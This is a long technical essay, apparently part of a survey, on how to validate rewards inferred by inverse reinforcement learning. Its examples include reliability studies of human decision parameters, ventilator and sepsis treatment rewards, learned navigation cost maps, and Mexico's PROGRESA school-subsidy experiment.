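Equivalent rewards can look different even on a common scale. If one session of the two-street commute yielded Reward A and the next yielded Reward B, the weights would disagree completely although the driver had done the same thing both times. Researchers can avoid this by using the same features and conventions in every session, or by comparing what the rewards imply. For example, the distance that Skalse and Abate used would be zero between A and B as long as the roads stayed the same. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024),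 which reused the records of the ten motorway drivers, also avoids comparing arbitrary choices of weights. It tested which of several plausible, hand-written rewards were compatible with each driver's behaviour.

Observing more people does not always resolve the ambiguity. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that demonstrators in suitably different environments can reveal a shared reward up to a constant. They also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the situation changes regardless of anyone's actions, as rain over Lake Como does. Adding a bonus for rainy days to the dam operator's reward would not change any release of water, so the records cannot show whether the operator values rain.

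### Do people differ, or is the method unstable?

When two drivers get different weights on a common scale, they may want different things, or the method's estimates may vary by chance. Researchers can check by fitting each driver's odd-numbered and even-numbered trips separately. If the weights from one driver's two sets of trips differ as much as the weights from two different drivers, grouping drivers by their weights means little. On Twitter, researchers could redraw the random 1% of tweets and see whether the same accounts still end up in the same groups.

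Prediction across sessions is a stricter test. *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* tested 30 people twice, about a week apart. Each person's parameters from one session predicted that person's choices in the other better than the group's parameters did. Unstable fitting could not easily produce this result, because random errors in a person's parameters would make the predictions worse.

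Researchers can also simulate people whose parameters never change. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found poor to moderate reliability in real participants' parameters, although simulations showed that the procedure could have detected good reliability in stable people. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach on a larger scale, giving 90 people seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. The ICCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.99. Simulated people with fixed parameters had near-perfect ICCs under the same analysis, so ordinary measurement noise does not explain the lower figures.

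Schurr and colleagues then looked for causes. In a task where participants had to learn when to press a key and when to hold back, practice weakened their tendency to press for rewards and hold back to avoid punishments. They made fewer random responses when they were in a better mood. Even so, unexplained variation was the largest contributor for four of the task's six parameters. The most reliable parameter, with an ICC of 0.99, measured how strongly rewards and punishments affected people, and it rose steadily with practice, so a high ICC doesn't guarantee that a weight has stayed the same.

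Zorowitz and colleagues showed how a change of strategy can look like a change in what people want. Their participants played a version of the same task in which they learned which robots to repair. Between the first session and the second, three days later, the fitted sensitivity to rewards and to punishments nearly tripled. People are unlikely to have come to care three times as much about points. Some had apparently noticed that each robot needing repair had a counterpart that should be left alone, so they could work out one answer from the other. The lowest reliability in this experiment was 0.379. When the researchers changed the mix of robots so that this shortcut no longer worked, reliability in a new group of participants ranged from 0.696 to 0.989, which showed that some of the earlier instability had come from the task.

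Low agreement over time can also come from the fitting. One parameter in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* had an ICC of 0.04, which rose to 0.40 when the researchers removed a few influential data points. An ICC that depends so heavily on a few points is weak evidence about whether people change.

Comparisons between datasets are harder still, because the people, the task and the meaning of the features may all differ. Pike and colleagues kept the people constant by giving the same participants all five tasks. Parameters meant to measure the same thing were mostly unrelated across tasks. The strongest link they tested, between two measures of how consistently people chose the better option, was only 0.345 even after they allowed for measurement error. A statistical model that grouped parameters by task fitted better than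 one that grouped them by what they seemed to measure, although neither fitted well. If a person's "reward sensitivity" in one task is a poor predictor of their "reward sensitivity" in another, there is little reason to treat either as a general fact about what the person values.

### Stable weights from a wrong model

Agreement is weaker evidence that inferred rewards are correct than it may seem, because a method can make the same mistake every time. If the German drivers with misleadingly low collision weights had made the same lane changes a month later, the model would probably have given them low weights again, and its measured reliability would have been high despite the error.

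Inferred rewards can also agree because people share habits. Four of the ten drivers in the motorway simulation had inferred rewards with a high weight on keeping right. They may value an empty left lane, or they may all have learned the same rule of the road. In the extreme case, someone picks the same option every time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that such a person could be indifferent between all the options or could value only that one. Observing more identical choices would not show which is true.

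The dam study may contain a shared error of this kind. The team describes the flood penalty as applying to small releases when the lake is high, and the drought penalty as applying to large releases when it is low. But the published formulas for both depend only on the size of the release. If the team used them as printed, any dry period that forced the operator to release less water could make the operator seem increasingly concerned about drought. The researchers also warn that badly chosen features tend to produce extreme weights, with all the weight on one feature. Two of their results, the driver with a weight of 1.00 and the flood weight of 0.94, are close enough to this pattern to need checking.

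### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator already knows how to get what they want. Suppose a viewer consistently enjoys thrillers more than comedies by 1 unit of reward, but has seen few of either. For the first 100 evenings the viewer chooses evenly, and for the next 100, having learned the difference, picks thrillers 73% of the time. A researcher who fits the two periods separately will infer a preference of 0 and then 1, and may conclude that the viewer's taste changed or that the method is unreliable. If the researcher pools the periods, thrillers make up 61.5% of choices and the inferred preference is 0.47, which mistakes the viewer's early ignorance for a weaker preference.

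Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer can infer in such cases. In one of their models, the only assumption is that the learner's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero:

(1/T) Σ [R(best action) − R(action taken at time t)] → 0

The sum runs over the T choices so far. An observer of this learner can identify the best action by assuming that the latest choice was right. But the observer cannot in general recover how much better that action is than the others, however long the record, because the learner may stop trying the alternatives.

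Their other model is closer to the viewer example. The learner follows the softmax rule, with reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Because the learner still chooses worse options now and then, its choices show how much worse those options are. An observer who pools all past choices can recover the whole reward, up to a constant, if the learner's estimates improve fast enough. With 1,000 more evenings at 73%, the viewer's pooled preference would rise from 0.47 to 0.90, as the early evenings count for less and less of the average. The result assumes that the true reward stays fixed, so it would not help with a viewer who really was losing interest in comedies.

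*Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* retested young people about every nine months and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.48 in the early rounds and higher ones later. Real development may explain some of the low correlations, since it lowers a reliability coefficient just as measurement error does.

The same problem affects the dam's history. The team describes 1946 to 1959 as a period when the operator was trying out policies on a new dam, yet it inferred weights from those years as if the releases already reflected settled aims. The change after the 1987 flood is also ambiguous, because an operator who began to think floods twice as likely would take much the same precautions as one who began to mind them twice as much. The weights can't show whether the operator's beliefs or priorities changed, but the operator's own flood forecasts from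 before and after 1987 might.

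## Intensive care and vehicle cost maps: experts inspect the inferred reward

The changing weights for Lake Como seem credible partly because they match what people already knew about its floods and droughts. An inferred reward has face validity if it looks plausible to people who know the task. Inspecting a reward needs no new data, and it gives more direct evidence than a prediction score of whether the reward matches what someone values. In intensive care, experts usually inspect a short list of weights, while in vehicle navigation they inspect a cost map, which shows the penalty for driving over each patch of ground.

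### Seven weights for ventilator care

Taking a patient off a ventilator too early risks complications, and waiting too long makes the hospital stay more expensive. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer how clinicians balance the two. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They left out patients who died or spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, and kept 707 admissions in which clinicians used the sedative propofol. They fitted the reward to 566 admissions and tested it on the other 141.

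The situation had 13 features, including age, heart rate, several measures of oxygen supply and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Every ten minutes, the model chose whether the ventilator should be on or off and which of four levels of propofol to give, so there were eight possible actions. The reward was a weighted sum of seven terms based on a Philadelphia hospital's guidelines for removing the breathing tube. The algorithm looked for weights between 0 and 1 that added up to 1.

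| Term | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| C1: reward for heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity in the normal range | 0.26 |
| C2: penalty for a sudden change in any of these | 0.06 |
| C3: reward for taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4: reward for each step the patient stays off it | 0.12 |
| C5: penalty for each oxygen measure out of range while the patient is off it | 0.08 |
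| C6: cost of each step the patient stays on it | 0.28 |
| C7: penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and limiting extra time on the ventilator. As validation, they compared the model's actions with those of clinicians in the test admissions. They did the same for a model with seven equal weights and for three models with random weights.

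| Weights | Ventilator action matched | Sedative level matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random (range of three) | 35–46% | 39–54% | 14–24% |

The inferred weights beat equal weights by only 0.4 percentage points, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer them. Yu and colleagues call it surprising that such different weights perform so similarly. The 99.7% match on ventilator actions is also less impressive than it looks. Test admissions averaged about 1,065 steps, so if clinicians switched the ventilator on or off twice per admission, a rule that never switched it would match them 99.8% of the time.

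Their abstract adds that clinicians pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen measures. This comes from an analysis in which age, heart rate and breathing rate were the patient features that most influenced the model's actions. But the same three features had the most influence when the weights were equal, so the finding does not depend on the weights inferred from clinicians.

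Clinicians' guidelines shaped the seven terms, but Yu and colleagues report no review of the weights by any clinician. A reviewer would probably have had questions. Putting a patient back on the ventilator carries a penalty of 0.02, while each ten-minute step on it costs 0.28. Apart from the extra ventilator time that follows, the reward therefore treats a failed attempt to wean a patient as no worse than 43 seconds on the machine. (The text describes C6 as a cost per hour, which would make it about four minutes.)

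The sign of C6 is also in doubt, and neither sign produces a trade-off like the one clinicians face. The text calls C6 a cost, but the published formula adds it to the reward. Suppose all three of a patient's oxygen measures are out of range. If C6 is a cost, each step on the ventilator scores −0.28 and each step off it scores 0.12 − 3 × 0.08 = −0.12. The ventilator terms then favour taking this patient off, and only the effect on vital signs could justify waiting. If C6 is a reward, each step on the ventilator scores 0.28, which is more than any patient can score by coming off (0.18 at first and 0.12 per step afterwards). The ventilator terms then favour keeping even a recovered patient on the machine.

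Even so, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as an example of inferring clinicians' "implicit tradeoffs" from records.

### Sepsis: wrong signs and pure oxygen

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, inferred rewards from the records of 14,012 sepsis patients in the same Boston database. Each hour, the model chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward had the form

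R = Σ W_i tanh(S_i)

where each S_i is the change in one indicator over the hour and W_i is its weight. The tanh function limits the effect of very large changes. Some indicators came from diagnostic guidelines. The researchers added blood oxygen pressure and clotting time because another algorithm had picked them out as the best predictors of death.

One of the indicators is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Yu and Huang note that earlier studies penalised increases in lactate, but their own formula counts an increase as positive. The fitting could have corrected this by giving lactate a negative weight. Yu and Huang do not publish the inferred weights, so a clinician who spots the problem cannot tell whether it affected the result.

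Yu and Huang validated the rewards by estimating how many patients would have died if an artificial clinician had pursued each one. Estimated mortality was 11.3% for the best of seven combinations of indicators and 17.2% for the worst, compared with 14.5% under the real clinicians. These estimates are evidence about which treatment policy is best for patients, not about what the clinicians were pursuing. Overall, the artificial clinicians gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the real ones. Either the real clinicians were poor at pursuing their own aims or the inferred rewards were not theirs, and the mortality estimates can't show which. Yu and Huang report no clinician's opinion on the question.

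Such estimates can also depend heavily on the reward used to calculate them. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained ventilator policies on hand-written rewards. Of 17,182 policies that performed well at first, 44% did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between short-term and long-term goals in the reward used for evaluation.

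Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, relied more on inspection. They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted each group's measurements into 200 typical conditions. They inferred a reward for each condition, discarded the half of patients whose treatment differed most from what those rewards implied, and inferred the rewards again from the remaining patients. They then checked whether the 25 conditions with the highest rewards looked healthy and the 25 with the lowest looked dangerous.

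For sepsis, the highest-reward conditions after pruning all had patients breathing 100% oxygen. Clinicians normally reserve pure oxygen for patients in serious trouble, so the high reward is questionable. The lowest-reward conditions averaged 94% oxygen, which suggests a problem that a prediction score could easily have missed, either in the oxygen records or in how the researchers filled gaps in them.

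Their study also shows how expectations can affect an inspection. They describe the best conditions for low blood pressure as generally closer to clinical norms after pruning. But creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and two liver enzymes, which were already high, rose slightly. One enzyme went from 120.9 to 122.5 units per litre and the other from 200.6 to 203.1. When the researchers discarded half of the patients at random as a control, these enzymes rose by similar amounts, 0.4 and 3.2. Pruning clearly mattered only in the worst conditions, where it raised the first enzyme from 400 to 813, while random pruning barely changed it.

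Bovenzi and colleagues also conclude that Black patients with low blood pressure would benefit more from consensus treatment than White patients. They measured that benefit with the inferred reward, so the conclusion depends on the reward being right. They found no link between discarding a patient's record and the patient dying in hospital, although they note that death is only one outcome.

Some newer clinical work makes more modest claims about the inferred reward. *Smart Imitator* learns from clinical decisions of varying quality and describes the reward it infers as an approximation to one of several that could explain those decisions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) treats any reward function as an imperfect observation of the real objective.

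### What researchers have asked clinicians

Researchers have shown clinicians models of medical decisions, but mainly to find out which were easiest to understand. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) used the records of 1,737 patients to model how doctors decide whether to order a brain scan for people who may have Alzheimer's disease. They showed nine clinicians from four countries two descriptions of the decisions. One was an inferred reward function, and the other, produced by their own method, showed how sure a doctor had to be of each diagnosis before ordering a scan. Seven of the nine preferred the second. If each had chosen by coin toss, at least seven would have picked the second about 9% of the time.

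In *POETREE* (2022), five physicians compared that second description with decision trees, the method the study proposed, and all preferred the trees. The results of each survey therefore favoured the researchers' own method. The physicians in the *POETREE* survey first heard a short presentation about the researchers' goals, which may have influenced them.

A clear description can still be wrong. Hüyük and colleagues showed this with a simulated doctor who overestimated how reliable a test was and declared a patient healthy only when about 90% sure. Their method recovered the 90% threshold. A rival method, which assumed the doctor knew the test's true reliability, reproduced much the same behaviour but put the threshold at 70%. A clinician might find either figure plausible, and the researchers could tell which was right only because they had programmed the doctor.

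### A cost map of Milton Keynes

A cost map shows a reward function with the signs reversed. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) learned such maps for a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle paths in Milton Keynes, England. Over a year, 13 people drove it for more than 120 km. The researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 paths of about 15 metres each and kept 5% of them for testing.

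Laser scanners measured the ground around the cart. The software divided a square 25 metres across into 10,000 cells and recorded each cell's average height, how much the height varied within it, and whether the scanners could see it. A neural network turned these measurements into a reward for each cell. The researchers then computed where a driver pursuing that reward would probably go and corrected the network with

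change in likelihood per unit of reward = μ_D − E[μ]

Here μ_D is how often the human drivers entered a cell, and E[μ] is how often the model predicted they would. If drivers entered a cell on 30% of trips and the model predicted 20%, the difference is 0.10 and training raises the cell's reward. If the model predicted visits to a cell drivers avoided, the difference is negative and training lowers its reward.

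The researchers compared three network designs with the hand-made map that their vehicles already used. That map treated large height differences as obstacles, enlarged those obstacles to allow for the vehicle's size, and ruled out any ground the scanners couldn't detect.

Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that there is "no ground-truth in costs". But they knew that the paths people had driven were free of collisions, so they added artificial paths that ran into obstacles and tested whether each learned cost map could separate the two. For each map, they set the cost limit so that every collision path exceeded it.

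| Map | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Distance from human path (lower is better) | Safe paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Learned, pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Learned, two-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |

A cost map's appearance can mislead. The pooling network's map was smoother than the standard network's far from the cart, where laser readings are sparse, and seemed to represent the ground better. But when the researchers set the limit strictly enough to exclude every collision, the network also rejected every safe path. They say that keeping wrongly accepted collisions below 5% was often easy, so the rejection of all safe paths may depend on a few difficult cases.

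The learned map also worked better with faulty equipment. In a test with a misaligned scanner, where an error of as little as one degree can create false obstacles, the hand-made map rejected 97.1% of safe paths and the two-scale network rejected 52.5%. This is a practical advantage, but it makes the map harder to interpret as a picture of what drivers value, because the network had learned to correct an error in its input data. The Google model did the same when it gave a large reward to a road wrongly marked as private.

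### Ground where nobody drove

Inspection showed that obstacles had blurred edges in all the learned maps, which Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute to people mostly driving along the middle of paths. The training formula gives no correction for a cell that neither the drivers nor the model's predicted paths enter (0 − 0 = 0). The network still gives that cell a cost, but only by extrapolating from similar-looking ground elsewhere. Someone inspecting the finished map can't tell from it whether a cost is based on hundreds of drives or none.

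A follow-up study, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016), found false obstacles starting about 13 metres from the cart, which was the length of the recorded paths used for training. Beyond that distance, the predicted paths sometimes entered cells that the recorded paths never reached, so training made the ground there look dangerous. Someone who knew the site could see that the obstacles were not there, and the distance at which they began suggested the cause.

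The hand-made map wrongly marked gentle slopes and underpasses as impassable because their height readings varied too much, and it could mark stairs as passable because each step was low enough. The researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the hand-made map first and then corrected it with the recorded drives. The corrected network marked slopes as passable and stairs as impassable. Its predicted paths were also closer to the human paths, at an average distance of 0.182, compared with 0.218 for a network trained only on the drives and 0.286 for the hand-made map.

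Later work has looked for ways to expose or correct errors where demonstrations are few. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) warn that learned maps often give wrong costs with high confidence, and they train cost functions that also estimate their own uncertainty. In off-road trials, people had to intervene 57% less often with these cost functions than with a map based only on the shape of the ground.

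Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) made inspection part of the training in *CREStE*. Wherever their robot's planned path differed from the human's, the software generated several alternatives and a person marked the unwanted ones. The next round of training lowered the reward for those paths. In tests on city streets and trails, people intervened 70% less often per trip than with the best earlier methods. Judging a path against a photograph is also easier than judging thousands of costs. But once a person's objections have gone into the training, that person's approval is no longer an independent test, so the count of interventions on new streets is better evidence.

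Inspection still finds faults in recent maps. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that a learned map correctly marked steep banks and water as costly, even though they looked like grass from above, but set costs too high where grass met brush. The study links this to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable ground.

### How a plausible reward can mislead

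Weights are harder to inspect than maps because their meaning depends on the scale of each feature. The "physiological stability" term in the ventilator study scores each vital sign with the formula

1/(1 + e^−(v − v_min)) − 1/(1 + e^−(v − v_max)) + ½

where v is the measurement and v_min and v_max are the limits of the normal range. Suppose the measurements enter in their usual units. With limits of 60 and 130, a rise in heart rate from 100 to 150 beats per minute lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5. Blood acidity is measured in pH, where a fall from 7.4 to 7.0 can be life-threatening. With limits of 7.3 and 7.45, this fall lowers the score by only about 0.001.

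A clinician who saw only a weight of 0.26 on stable vital signs would probably approve, because the weights don't show that the formula almost ignores one of the three signs. This flaw could also help explain why heart rate and breathing rate had so much influence on the model's actions.

Correlated features can also mislead a reviewer. Heart rate and breathing rate often rise together in a struggling patient, so two rewards that divide the weight between them differently can predict much the same treatment. A reviewer might still reject one as absurd and accept the other. Reviewers can make the same mistake with equivalent rewards, because some look much stranger than others.

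Experts can also explain almost any result once they have seen it. Yu and colleagues justify the importance of age by noting that older patients recover less well, and the importance of heart rate by its role in physiological stability. If oxygen measures had ranked highest instead, they could have cited the guidelines, which list three such measures. Their explanations are weak evidence for the inferred reward because they could have explained a different ranking just as easily.

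### Blinded reviewers and decoy rewards

A better test would make it possible for the inferred reward to lose. Researchers could show clinicians the ventilator weights alongside several decoys, in random order and without saying which came from the data. The reviewers should have had no part in the study, and whoever runs the sessions should not know the answer either. Each decoy would check for a different problem:

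| Decoy | What it would mean if reviewers liked it as much as the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Seven equal weights | Reviewers see no benefit from fitting the weights to data |
| The inferred weights, shuffled among the terms | Reviewers are approving the list of terms, whatever the weights |
| Weights inferred after swapping actions between patients at random | The method produces plausible weights even from meaningless data |
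| The inferred weights with one sign reversed | Reviewers are not examining the rewards closely |

If 12 clinicians each tried to pick the inferred reward out of these five, guessing would give 2.4 correct answers on average, and six or more only 2% of the time. This assumes they guess independently, but clinicians trained on the same guidelines may all favour the same option, so researchers should repeat the test with rewards inferred from several hospitals. Bovenzi and colleagues used random pruning with the same logic, but to check their own reading of the results rather than a reviewer's.

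Before seeing any rewards, the clinicians should also write down what they expect, in units they use at work, such as how many extra hours on the ventilator they would accept to avoid having to put a patient back on it. If most of them answered in hours, the 43 seconds implied by the inferred weights would be an obvious failure that nobody could explain away afterwards. The researchers should write down beforehand which answers would count against the reward.

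For a cost map, people who know the site could mark impassable ground on photographs before they see the map. They should mark many places where nobody drove, since prediction tests provide the least evidence about those. The decoys could include the hand-made map and a map learned from mirror images of the recorded paths. If reviewers rated the mirrored map as highly as the one learned from the real paths, that would suggest their approval depended little on where people had driven.

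### What experts know that records leave out

Defenders of inspection can reply that experts know things that are missing from the data. Yu and colleagues give an example. Their first algorithm did not converge, which they attribute to features tied to a patient's length of stay and the number of times the patient went on and off the ventilator. These features depend partly on bed shortages and doctors' personal strategies, which were not included in the model. A clinician from the ward might know that a patient stayed on the ventilator overnight because of staffing, whereas the algorithm would infer a preference for waiting.

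*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) builds on this idea. It argues that earlier work treated a clinician's departure from the model's policy as evidence of error. It proposes to learn from cases where clinicians override a system's recommendations, because an override may reflect judgement that the system lacks. Clinicians can also be wrong to override, so the reasons they give still need checking.

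The Milton Keynes follow-up provides firmer evidence for the defenders. The experts put their knowledge into a hand-made map before the test. On held-out paths, starting from that map reduced the average distance from human paths by 17% compared with learning from drives alone.

The reply is stronger when experts object than when they approve. If a clinician says lactate has the wrong sign, someone can check the formula, and if a driver says the cart can manage a slope, someone can visit the slope. A reviewer who says the weights look about right gives the researchers nothing specific to check, and may be describing what the guidelines recommend rather than what clinicians do on a busy night. Reviewers from another hospital can judge whether an inferred aim is sensible, but they can't confirm that the clinicians in Boston had it.

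## School subsidies in Mexico: predicting behaviour after a change in public policy

Researchers can also test an inferred reward by waiting for people's circumstances to change, or changing them, and comparing what people then do with what the reward predicted. Such a transfer test can separate rewards that fit past behaviour equally well. The best-known example comes from economics. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school, starting in randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a structural model of parents' choices to families who had received no payments, used it to predict the effect of paying them, and checked the prediction against the experiment. In the published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006) say that the predicted effects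 "track the experimental results", but the detailed results in the 2003 working paper are more mixed.

### The experiment and its precedents

The experiment covered 506 villages, of which 320 received the programme and 186 served as controls. Parents received money for each child in grades 3 to 9 who attended at least 85% of school days. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth. The cash, together with some health and nutrition aid, averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income. Payments began in autumn 1998, so the surveys cover one school year before that and one after.

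Todd and Wolpin studied only families who sold no farm produce, so they did not have to model farm work. That left 1,362 families in the control villages and 1,949 in the programme villages. They fitted the model to the control families in both school years and to the programme families in the year before the payments. They held back the data on the programme families' behaviour in the first year of payments.

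David Wise used this design earlier, in a 1985 housing study. Todd and Wolpin (2023) write in *The Best of Both Worlds* that, as far as they know, it was the first study to use a held-out group from a randomised experiment. The experiment offered a rent subsidy to some low-income families, chosen at random. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the families without the subsidy, predicted the subsidy's effect on the others, and compared the prediction with the measured effect. Few economists did the same over the next two decades.

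Earlier studies had tested predictions against changes that nobody randomised. In the 1970s, McFadden and colleagues forecast demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it opened and later checked the forecast against actual use. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. Their structural model, fitted only to data from before the offer, predicted departures better than a statistical model that inferred no preferences.

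Randomisation makes a failed forecast easier to interpret. The held-out families in Mexico faced new incentives, unlike the held-out taxi trips, which came from the same roads as the rest. Apart from those incentives, the families differed from the control families only by chance. In their later review, Todd and Wolpin therefore argue that an inaccurate forecast is evidence of a problem with the model rather than of differences between the groups.

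### Wages in place of a missing subsidy

No family in the fitting data had ever received money for sending a child to school. Public schools charged no fees either, so the researchers couldn't observe how parents responded to different prices. But a child who attends school gives up the chance to earn a wage, and wages varied between families.

Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a simplified model of one child and one year. If the child works, the family has the parents' income y plus the child's wage w. If the child attends school, the family has only y, but the parents also get a benefit worth α + ε pesos, where α is the average benefit and ε varies randomly between families. They choose school if α + ε is greater than w. If ε follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

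P(school) = 1 − F((w − α)/σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of b pesos for attending gives

P(school with subsidy) = 1 − F((w − b − α)/σ)

The subsidy therefore has the same effect as lowering the child's wage by b. Suppose α is 6,000 pesos a year and σ is 3,000. Then half of families choose school if their children could earn 6,000 pesos, and 84% do if their children could earn 3,000. This lets us predict, before any family has received a subsidy, that 3,000 pesos should raise attendance in the first group from 50% to 84%.

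Wage data were scarce because only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay. The paper's comparison of real and predicted wages uses 114 observations for boys and 49 for girls. The wages of working children are also a poor guide to what other children could have earned, since children with good offers are more likely to work. Todd and Wolpin estimate that the average wage offer was only about a third of the average wage of children who worked.

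The model inferred the missing wage offers using the distance from the village to the nearest city, on the assumption that distance affects wages but not how much parents value schooling. This assumption is open to question, because a nearby city might also offer jobs that require more schooling. The fitted model overpredicted the wages of working boys by about 10% and of working girls by 28%, which is a concern when the forecast depends on wages.

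In the full model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will attend school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The reward depends on the family's consumption, the number of children, their schooling and the time they spend at home. Parents plan until the mother is 59 but cannot save or borrow. There are three types of family, with different preferences, earnings and rates of failing a school year.

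### Predicted and measured attendance

The next table compares predicted attendance with actual attendance in the programme villages during the first year of payments.

| Children | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 6–11 | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Boys 6–11 | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Girls 12–13 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Boys 12–13 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
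| Girls 14–15 | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Boys 14–15 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

(The paper prints the two figures for girls aged 14–15 the other way round, but only this order is consistent with the 74.4% for girls aged 12–15.)

For the whole group aged 12 to 15, the model's predictions are within a percentage point of actual attendance. For the oldest children, it overpredicts attendance by about six points for girls and four for boys. Nearly all the younger children were already in school, so they provide little information about the subsidy.

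A model could predict attendance well by assuming that little would change, so the effect of the subsidy is a better test. Todd and Wolpin measured this effect by comparing programme villages with control villages, programme villages before and after the payments began, and the changes in the two sets of villages. For three groups of unsubsidised children, they calculated the predicted effect by subtracting the children's actual attendance from their predicted attendance with the subsidy. The table gives the range of results in percentage points.

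| Children | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Girls 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

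The forecast for girls aged 12 to 15 is good. For boys, every predicted effect is larger than every measured one, and in the last row the smallest prediction is more than twice the largest measurement. The model predicted similar effects for both sexes, but the experiment found a clearly larger effect for girls in these families.

### How demanding was the test?

The model's prediction of overall attendance was close partly because it underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated the subsidy's effect, and these errors offset each other. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted that 61.8% of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend school, while 66.5% did. For boys it predicted 68.8%, and the actual figure was 72.5%. For families in the programme that year, it predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by 11.7 percentage points for girls and 12.1 for boys.

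The measured effects are also uncertain. The 1998 comparison between programme and control villages includes only 399 girls and 444 boys aged 12 to 15. A simple calculation from those numbers gives 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to 17 points for girls and −4.5 to 12 points for boys. The real intervals are probably wider, because children in the same village have much in common. The girls' result is therefore compatible with almost any moderate effect, and the boys' result doesn't firmly refute the model. Todd and Wolpin note that in the full experiment, which also includes farming families, the effect on boys was larger, and similar to the effect on girls.

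Todd and Wolpin already knew the programme's results when they made the forecast. Their working paper cites evaluations of the programme from 2000, one of which Todd had co-written. They kept the outcome data out of the fitting, but they chose the form of the reward partly by how well it fitted the other data, and their knowledge of the experiment could have influenced that choice. A forecast published before the payments began would have been stronger evidence.

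As with taxi routes, it also matters whether a simpler method would have done as well. The 2003 paper doesn't test a rival forecast, but the simplified model suggests one. Take a family in which the parents earn 12,000 pesos, the child could earn 6,000 and the subsidy is 2,000. The family has 14,000 pesos if the child attends school and 18,000 if the child works. An unsubsidised family in which the parents earn 14,000 and the child could earn 4,000 has the same options. If parents care only about total income, a researcher could forecast attendance in the first family by observing families like the second. The researcher would still need to estimate what children could earn, but wouldn't need a detailed reward function. A good forecast is therefore stronger evidence that parents treat wages and subsidies alike than that every term in their inferred reward is correct.

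### Using the experiment to fit the model

That assumption cannot be checked without families who have received a subsidy. A working child may keep part of the wage, for instance, so parents may respond more to 1,000 pesos of subsidy than to 1,000 pesos of lost wages. They may also respond less, if they doubt the payments will last. The simplified model can represent this with a factor κ, the value to parents of a peso of subsidy relative to a peso of wages:

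P(school with subsidy) = 1 − F((w − κb − α)/σ)

With κ = 1, the subsidy of 3,000 pesos in the earlier example raises attendance from 50% to 84%. With κ = 0.5, attendance rises only to 69%. Before anyone receives a subsidy, b is zero, so every value of κ fits the data equally well. Todd and Wolpin therefore had to assume that κ was 1.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) argue in *Education Choices in Mexico* for using the experimental data to fit the model. According to Todd and Wolpin, an earlier version of the model included subsidised families and allowed subsidies and children's wages to affect schooling differently. It also treated the family differently, with parents choosing the schooling that would maximise each child's lifetime income, without weighing one child's schooling against another's or deciding how many children to have.

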